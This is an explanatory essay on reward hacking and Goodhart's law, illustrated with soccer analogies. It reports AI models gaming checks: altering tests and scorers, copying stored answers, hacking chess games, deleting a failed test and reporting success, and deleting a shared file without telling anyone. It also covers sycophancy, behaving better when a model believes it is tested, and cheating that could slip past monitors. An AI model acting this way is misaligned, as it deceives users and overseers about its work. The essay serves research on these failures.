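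El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They estimate how selective one can safely be when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. The limit is roughly the top 14% if the errors are heavy-tailed, compared with about one in 50 billion, by their approximation, if the errors are normal.

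A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) illustrates the weak form. Its reward favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Similarly, because of the typing slips, a club that compares 1,000 players does worse than one that stops at 20, but no worse than one that signs someone at random.

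Selection can do worse than that if the error depends on quality. If the scout most overrates reckless players, a wider search will find more reckless ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, where the goal falls without limit. Lighter tails are not always safer. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), where error is largest when the goal is low, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

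This dependence probably explains why the gold scores fell. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold scores would have kept rising. Rare, enormous errors are an unlikely cause, because Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly thin-tailed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

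Some remedies therefore rely less on the highest score. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested picking actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, and found only a modest benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) had more success with pessimism, which means assuming the worst where estimates are uncertain. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew, but with pessimism it kept rising.

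### Why the turn comes late

Skalse and colleagues proved that harmful changes of policy exist for nearly every proxy. Karwowski and colleagues explain why training often finds helpful changes first. The same visit counts form a many-sided shape with flat walls, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the directions that raise the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, both improve while training moves through the interior. When training reaches a wall, it has to turn and move along the wall, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

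For example, a simplified team takes x long shots and plays y through balls (passes behind the defence) per match, and has the energy for 11 in total. The true value of its play is x + 2y, but the coach pays a bonus of 3x + y. The team starts with one long shot and two through balls.

The bonus grows fastest if the team adds three long shots for each extra through ball. When the team reaches seven long shots and four through balls, the bonus has risen from 5 to 25 and the true value from 5 to 15. The players then have no energy left, so they can raise the bonus only by replacing through balls with long shots. At 11 long shots and no through balls, the bonus is 33 and the true value has dropped to 11.

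Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its rate in open space. Here the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71% of the open-space rate. Along the energy limit the bonus grows at only 45% of that rate, so the team stops when it reaches the limit, with a true value of 15. A coach who wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees would have a threshold of 34% and would continue.

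In their experiments on small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall. The coach in the example also misses the best style, 11 through balls, which is worth 22.

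### Correlations that break

*Correlated Proxies* starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking something that goes with success there. It therefore calls a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

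In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate traffic, and average speed was used as a proxy for short journeys. Higher average speed does mean shorter journeys when cars drive normally. But when the self-driving cars were optimised for average speed, they blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while everyone behind them waited indefinitely.

The paper proves a lower limit on the true gain, with each reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

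true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of distance from ordinary behaviour. It penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL does. Suppose r is 0.6 and χ² is 1. A proxy gain of up to 0.8 then does not guarantee any true gain, but a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17.

Training with a penalty based on this formula helped in practice. In the language-model test, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Adding a penalty prevented this loss and raised the true reward slightly above the base policy's, to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty.

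For longer tasks, the paper recommends penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its individual actions. If a simulated insulin controller gives slightly less insulin than normal at every dose, the patient's glucose can still end up far outside the healthy range.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The table compares their max-min method with the earlier method, ORPO. Zero is the base policy's level.

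| Test | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method did far better in the worst case, but earned less true reward in the traffic and language-model tests. The comparison favours ORPO somewhat, since its designers chose its settings using the true reward, which is unknown in real use. Both methods need an estimate of the correlation, much as the stopping rule needs an angle.

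### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it had made the model overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

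OpenAI's tests before release did not catch this. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to exposing a fault in the same kind of signal.

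The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI didn't publish a curve of true quality over the course of training, so outsiders can't tell whether quality rose before it fell. OpenAI's account fits a bad change in the weights at least as well as it fits too much optimization against a fixed reward.

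### The four questions

A language model has far more information about the intended goal than the racing boat had, but this did not prevent the flattery. Over-optimisation can also happen without anyone seeking the reward. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged and only chooses among answers it would have written anyway, but that choice can still lower the gold score. This selection resembles the youth academy that keeps the children who shoot most more than it resembles the players who want a bonus.

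The soccer analogy is most misleading about how hard a score is optimized. Suppose a coach tries a new style in each of 38 league matches and keeps whichever earns the largest bonus. On the invented curve, which peaks at 147 tries, the coach would stop at a true score of 0.97, while results were still improving, and would reasonably conclude that the bonus works. At 60,000 tries, the true score would be down to 0.66. A season is too short to reveal this decline unless the players work out the loophole themselves, as Barbados did in a single match.

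OpenAI's new written instructions to the model helped within hours, though instructions like these would have been useless with the boat. The new instructions did not remove the behavior the model had learned in training, so OpenAI still had to go back to the earlier model.

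## Language models that cheat at chess and coding tests

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o partly through written instructions, because a language model can read them. Researchers can also ask a language model whether a shortcut fits the purpose of its task, which was impossible with the racing boat that circled in a lagoon. A model that has just taken a shortcut will often answer that the shortcut doesn't fit.

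### What METR found in 2025

The most detailed early evidence comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a research group that measures how much AI models can do on their own, gave models tasks in software development and AI research. It had first tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. OpenAI's o3 still cheated, sometimes by altering the tests or the scoring program, and sometimes by finding the stored answer used for checking and submitting it as its own work.

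o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a general set of tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it cheated every time. In RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, and METR suspects that this gave it the idea of cheating and made the program easier to get around. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and o3 used different supporting software for them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring program.

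METR probably missed some cases of cheating. It looked for them by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the records of each run. On an older model's runs, the score check found three real cases and the reading model found four, including two of the same ones. If the two methods miss cases independently, about one more case went undetected. Both methods would be more likely to miss a shortcut that earned an ordinary score and looked like ordinary code.

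METR also asked o3 whether its plan to copy the stored answer matched what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" all 10 times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its behaviour was what the user wanted, so it did not always identify cheating.

Telling o3 not to cheat made hardly any difference. METR added different instructions to one task, including a request to solve it in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of 20 when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, though METR expects the model could tell that scenario was contrived.

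People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. Participants also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Still, o3 cheated far more often, even though it could identify what METR wanted as well as they could on at least some tasks.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay from the same period, contrasts such cases with older ones in which a system found a loophole by trial and error. Recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then take the shortcut on purpose. METR found this in the reasoning o3 writes before it answers. OpenAI ran METR's detector on 2,752 past queries and shared the reasoning from the 15 most suspicious. That reasoning discussed cheating in much the same way as o3's visible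 answers.

### Cheating in 2026

The rates above come from a model that is long outdated. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The institute cautioned that such behaviour does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

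Cybersecurity tasks require a model to break into systems, and the line between the permitted target and the software that runs the test is easier to cross or overlook than in ordinary programming. For that reason, these figures don't show a rise from METR's 0.7%.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions could stop models from cheating on such tasks. The study gave 22 models 23 tasks under three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Adding a request to solve the task legitimately did not end the cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four showed signs of cheating more in response to a warning.

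Models also moved from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. English soccer players may have made a similar change in response to the crackdown on tackles from behind.

### Playing chess with an engine

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, asked models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they were. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, gives the figures from the August 2025 version of Palisade's paper. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won normally. In some runs it edited the file that stored the board, which few people would consider a fair reading of an instruction to win. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

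The chess experiments of late 2026 are harder to judge. Dean Valentine tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable, and Hoang's replication, described in the first section, covered the Astra half. A draw would count the same as a loss. The prompt listed a programming language and a chess library as available and did not forbid using an engine. With an engine's help, Astra won 19 games and drew one.

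A paragraph-long definition of "your own ability" stopped the engine use. Hoang then looked for shorter wordings, trying 41 prompts three times each and testing the five most promising in ten new games each.

| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| Original: "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| Paragraph defining "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| "Own reasoning" in place of "ability", no definition | 1 of 10 |
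| Definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The samples are small, but the wording clearly mattered. If it had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 53,130 chance that the five games without an engine were exactly the five with the long definition. The size of the effect is less certain, because a model that used the engine in 45% of games would play five in a row without it about one time in twenty. The difference between 0 and 3 games out of 10 could easily be luck.

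One reading of the original result is that Astra cheated. A test of chess ability normally requires players to choose their own moves, as Hoang accepts, and a person who used an engine in such a test would be disqualified. Astra also did not disclose that it used the engine, which counts somewhat against it, although the prompt did not ask how it chose its moves.

Hoang reads the instruction as ambiguous and thinks a model that OpenAI had trained to use tools could fairly count those tools as its own, much as an exam candidate might use a calculator left on the desk. The scoring rule supports this reading, because Astra lost all five games under the long definition, and a test in which only a win counts makes little sense if the player has no help. Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one, and that a good test should make it easy to tell which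 the model has done.

Brendan Long replied to Hoang that a tester can try every phrasing to see which one works, while a user has to know beforehand that the model will do what they mean. This is a strong objection to relying on better wording, but it doesn't settle whether Astra cheated, since a model can be dangerous to give work to whether it reads instructions carelessly or cheats deliberately.

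The change in behaviour does not settle the matter either, because a model that obeys explicit rules but exploits any gaps in them would also have stopped once it read the definition. The question METR asked o3 could help to distinguish the two explanations. A researcher could give Astra the original prompt in a fresh session and ask whether using an engine would defeat the purpose of the test. If Astra reliably said yes, the innocent explanation would be much less plausible. The results do show that Astra followed a clear definition, whereas o3 kept planning to cheat after METR told it not to.

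### The prompt as the proxy

Developers do not normally reward a model for each answer once it is in use, and METR points out that its tests did not reward the models for their scores either. METR calls the cheating "reward hacking" because that is the common term, and treats it as evidence of what the models learned in training. Similarly, a player who has spent years at a club that pays for shots on target might still shoot from thirty metres in an unpaid charity match.

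In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) describe reward hacking in a way that does not depend on how the model was trained. A user starts with an intention, which includes things the user takes for granted and options the user has already rejected. The prompt communicates only part of this intention, and the model works to satisfy the prompt. The intention corresponds to the true reward, and the prompt corresponds to the proxy. When a model follows the prompt literally but violates the intention, the paper calls this reward hacking in userspace.

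One of their examples is a request to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. A model can do this with tests that run every line and check nothing. Belenky and colleagues suggest asking, in each such case, what the user left out that made the shortcut the best response. This resembles Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument that a reward function is an incomplete contract, and it fits the chess games well, since Hoang closed the gap by adding a definition.

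It fits o3 less well. METR's instructions, like the customer's "Don't cheat" in the first section, ruled out what the model went on to plan. The proxy in those runs was therefore still the score.

Similar cases occur in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent asked to update a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The agent did not meet even the literal terms of the request, so the proxy, if there was one, was the user's approval of the report.

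A prompt may also be too vague to count as a proxy under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which requires a reward function that assigns a number to every outcome. "Tidy up this code" assigns no such numbers, and two people could disagree about whether a particular answer satisfies it.

The choice of name matters partly because it suggests a remedy. "Reward hacking" points to the rewards used in training, while the prompt-as-proxy view points to the request. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "reward hacking" for unintended solutions that training rewards, and describes models as "cheating" on evaluations. This usage seems better when nobody knows how the behaviour arose. "Specification gaming" covers a model that follows the letter of a prompt but defeats its purpose, and "cheating" covers one that breaks the prompt's rules. "Reward hacking" still fits when a model works towards a score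 it can see, as o3 did on RE-Bench, even if no one will train it on the result.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving AI agents. The site's AI classifier labelled only 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as "overeagerness", though one report can carry several labels.

### Gray Swan's tracker

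The newest models cheat much less on at least one independent test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the scenarios private so that they do not end up in training data.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

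The table shows some of the results. The OpenAI and Gemini 4 figures are from Gray Swan's own page, and the others are from Faisal.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

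OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its exact rank among the leaders is uncertain, but its gap with Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

These results are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce this kind of cheating, but weaker evidence of how a model will behave on a particular job. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. The first model would cheat much more often for a user whose work resembled that one scenario.

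*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found roughly the same pattern on another benchmark, with higher rates. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments but cheated often in two, averaging about 10% overall. Opus 5.5 averaged about 30%. The two models tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, so neither the rates nor the ranking carries over from one set of tasks to another.

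A model could also have a low cheating rate because it recognises tests. In one environment with an obvious temptation to cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it believes someone is watching, or the line may have clarified that its conduct mattered more than the result, much as Hoang's definition clarified the chess test. peralice calls the work very tentative.

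If Fable 5.2 recognised all of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests and its cheating fell in the same proportion, its cheating rate without that recognition would be about 20% instead of 4.1%. Nobody knows whether it did. Anthropic's audit of the closely related Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

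Every measured rate of cheating also depends on someone recognising it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges detect cheating in programming tasks very well when the case is unambiguous. Less clear cases can fool people too. When peralice's graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, peralice at first took the flags for false alarms because the model's description of its solution sounded honest. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the description did not match the numbers in the code.

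*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and automatically detects whether a model takes them, so it doesn't rely on judges. The count is therefore reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a model might also find one that nobody planted, or identify a planted one as bait.

METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise models whenever a monitor catches them cheating, the models may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. If blatant cheating disappeared, METR wrote, researchers would have to look more carefully for subtle cheating. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

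### The four questions

These models often knew the intended goal, which makes them much more like soccer players or Chicago teachers than the racing boat was. o3 could say that its plan went against the user's wishes. Astra's case is less clear, because the prompt allowed more than one reading. But o3 still behaved differently from most of the people in METR's comparison, who also knew what METR wanted and had money at stake.

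The models received no reward for their scores, but o3 planned around the scoring program, which the boat could not do. This does not settle whether training has taught models to pursue reward itself.

The tests themselves involved little optimisation of the proxy. Astra used the engine in its first and only attempt at each game, just as Barbados worked out the value of an own goal in a single match. But training had already involved a vast number of attempts at other tasks, so a short test can reveal habits that took much optimisation to form.

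Changing the rule had very different effects across models. Astra stopped using the engine as soon as it read a clear definition, much as Spanish players adjusted to three points for a win. The 22 models in Kouremetis's study cheated less under strict rules, but some found other methods. o3 hardly responded at all, so it seems more like a youth academy graduate who keeps taking long shots after the coach has asked him to stop. But the academy's graduates may never have learned that long shots were a problem, while o3 could explain the objection to what it was doing and did it anyway.

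## Do trained models pursue the reward itself?

OpenAI's o3 planned to cheat even though it could explain why the user would object. It may have been pursuing the score, as the players in the soccer story pursue the bonus, but the same behaviour could have other causes. A player who keeps shooting from thirty metres may want the money, have come to enjoy shooting, or be acting out of habit.

### What the reward does during training

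Many RL systems learn by a policy-gradient method. The policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, written θ. The network receives a description of the situation s, such as the positions of the players and the ball, and gives each action a a probability π(a|s). After the system has acted, the training procedure changes the numbers:

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which a small change to θ would most increase the probability of the action just taken. G is the return that followed, and α is a small constant that sets the step size. A positive return makes the action more likely in similar situations, a negative return makes it less likely, and a larger return means a larger change.

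A very simple player with a single number θ shoots with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise passes. At θ = 0 it shoots half the time, and the gradient for a shot is 0.5. If α is 0.1 and a shot earns a return of 1, θ rises to 0.05 and the probability of shooting rises to 51.2%. If the shot earns 10, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62.2%. If the shot earns 0, θ and the probability stay the same.

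The reward appears only in the formula for changing the network. The network's input is the situation on the pitch and does not include G. If a designer doubled every reward and halved α, the changes to the network would be exactly the same, so the player cannot detect how large the rewards are. After training, the designer can delete the reward function and the player will shoot as often as before.

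On average, these updates move the network towards a higher expected return. In that sense RL training does maximise reward, but that doesn't establish what the trained network aims at.

### Players who never saw a contract

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that RL will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

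In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever the robot has just done. Turner doubts that a robot clever enough to understand the button would seize it, because training has strengthened its routines for finding and binning rubbish, not thoughts about the button. The robot could also foresee that pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons instead of binning rubbish.

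People sometimes reason this way about themselves. *Reward Function Design* notes that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although the brain's reward system would favour taking it. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. That is admirable in a person, but an agent that did this would be hard to predict for the programmer who wrote its reward function.

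Sam Ringer, whose post is discussed in the first section, describes training from the network's point of view as waking up with no memories, doing various things, losing consciousness, and waking up slightly altered. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do, and killing the rest. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command even though none of them has ever been given a biscuit.

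The youth academy in the first section works similarly. Players who have read a contract can also look for new ways to earn the bonus, but the academy's graduates have no reason to.

### Objections from Ringer's readers

Several readers of Ringer's post thought the dog-breeding analogy made the contrast too sharp. One wrote that a breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas a gradient depends on how the network produces its actions. Training is therefore more like repeated surgery on one dog than breeding many. The soccer academy analogy needs the same correction, since the academy would have to adjust each player's habits after every shot as well as choose whom to keep.

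Another reader replied that a dog's brain never gets the biscuit either. The biscuit goes to the stomach, the brain rewires itself in response to signals from the tongue and nose, and the dog keeps sitting long after the biscuits stop. On this view, real incentives also work partly by shaping habits. Some people and animals do come to want the reward, so being shaped by a reward does not prevent a learner from wanting it.

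Other readers objected that the argument depends on the algorithm. Some systems receive past rewards as an input. Many others train the policy alongside a "critic" that predicts the return, and the two often share much of one network, so information about reward can reach the policy. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from 2024, notes that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and considers reward the target of a broad range of RL algorithms.

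One exchange was about what it means to pursue reward. Suppose that training rewards a model for each letter "e" in its output, and the model ends up trying to produce as many as it can. Ringer called this a model that maximises e's, while the other reader saw no difference between that and maximising reward. There is no difference as long as the rule stays the same. But if the programmer started rewarding the letter "a" instead and the model found out, it would switch letters only if it had been pursuing reward rather than e's.

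### Could training select a model that aims at its grader?

The most serious reply to Turner is that a model can score well by aiming at the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that a model which works out what its grader rewards will score well under almost any reward function. Training that favours high scores could therefore favour such a model.

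Turner argues that training favours everything that goes along with reward, not just the pursuit of reward. If robots get a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a robot that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

This answer is weaker when the reward has faults. Suppose that in a set of 100 programming tasks, five have tests that accept only an incorrect answer. A model that always writes correct code passes 95 tasks, while a model that aims to pass the tests could pass all 100. With perfect tests, both would pass all 100, so training on the scores would not favour either. Each fault therefore makes training more likely to favour a model that pays attention to its grader, although a model that learned a narrow trick for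 each fault would score just as well.

Pretraining also gives a language model knowledge of reward functions, test suites and AI companies that a randomly initialised network lacks. The model may therefore already be reasoning about its grader when it writes a high-scoring answer, and the training update then makes such reasoning more likely. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay had not analysed pretrained language models, and in 2025 accepted that their knowledge of reward made reward-seeking more likely than the essay had suggested. Turner still predicted that ordinary RL would not produce a reward optimiser, citing an Anthropic experiment in which a version of Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

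### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent that doesn't pursue reward may still pursue something its designer never wanted. Suppose a team of beginners learns everything it knows about soccer on one training ground. The coach correctly rewards them for scoring against the other side, but they attack the clubhouse end in every session, so scoring against their opponents and putting the ball in the net at that end have always earned the same reward. When the teams change ends at half-time in their first real match, the beginners keep attacking the clubhouse end and score own goals, though they pass and dribble as well as before.

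*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

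An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The gap is too large to be chance, but the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain it. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

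Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the system that learns to predict the return. It gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no detectable difference. They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right, so neither had learned about the coin. Even a part of the system that trains directly on reward may fail to identify what causes the reward.

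In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The agent had learned to pursue the means even though the designer rewarded only the end. This differs from the examples from Marklund and colleagues, in which the designer rewarded a means as if it were an end.

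One reader of Ringer's post argued that CoinRun does not support the selection view in particular. If a dog gets a biscuit for answering sums correctly and the answer is always 6, it will learn to put its paw on the 6, and this dog sees and wants the biscuit. The argument seems right, because CoinRun shows that a correct reward can leave the goal undetermined whether or not the learner wants the reward.

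More varied practice helps. The agent got much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, which is like a team attacking the far end in one session out of fifty. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that explored the new levels without any reward and produced two guesses about the goal. After a person looked at two pictures and chose between the guesses, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both guesses at once got it in 65.42%.

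The clearest case of an agent that did not pursue reward comes from DeepMind. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, although it could observe that it was getting negative reward.

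### Bad reward or bad practice?

The beginners' own goals could also have come from a bad reward. If another coach paid players for every ball that landed in the net by the clubhouse, forgetting that teams change ends, those players would also score own goals, and the two teams would look the same to a spectator.

Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by scoring the play with the reward used in training. If each team puts three balls into its own net in the second half, the team with the faulty bonus collects three more bonuses, while the beginners earn nothing. Circling in the lagoon scored very well, so by this test the racing boat had a bad reward. The CoinRun agent had a good reward, since it scored nothing for running past the coin.

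The two faults need different remedies. The beginners already have the right bonus and need to practise at both ends. The other team needs its bonus corrected, because practising at both ends would only teach it to find the clubhouse from either direction. The test is harder to apply when the reward comes from a model trained on human ratings, since the reward model may itself be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

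*Reward Function Design* points out that some agents judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, and that the reward corrects this estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. That is soon enough for a missed shot, but it may be too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or copy the agent out of the laboratory.

### How to measure reward-seeking

When the grader rewards helpful code, a language model that aims to help the user will write the same code as one that aims for a high score from the grader. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed.

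The researchers trained each model further on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, which described what various parties wanted. The documents never showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may take that for a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

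At first the documents described one party's preference at a time, but this failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the documents said that EU law favored a certain coding style, the model inferred that the leadership would support EU law and adopted the style. The final method therefore described two parties with opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B, and another copy learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will write in style A and the second in style B.

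The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The main measure was a gap in log-odds,

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)),

where R₁ is how often the model uses style A when the grader prefers it and the rival party does not, and R₂ is how often it does so when their preferences are reversed. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds allow a fair comparison between a common style and a rare one, whose rate has little room to fall.

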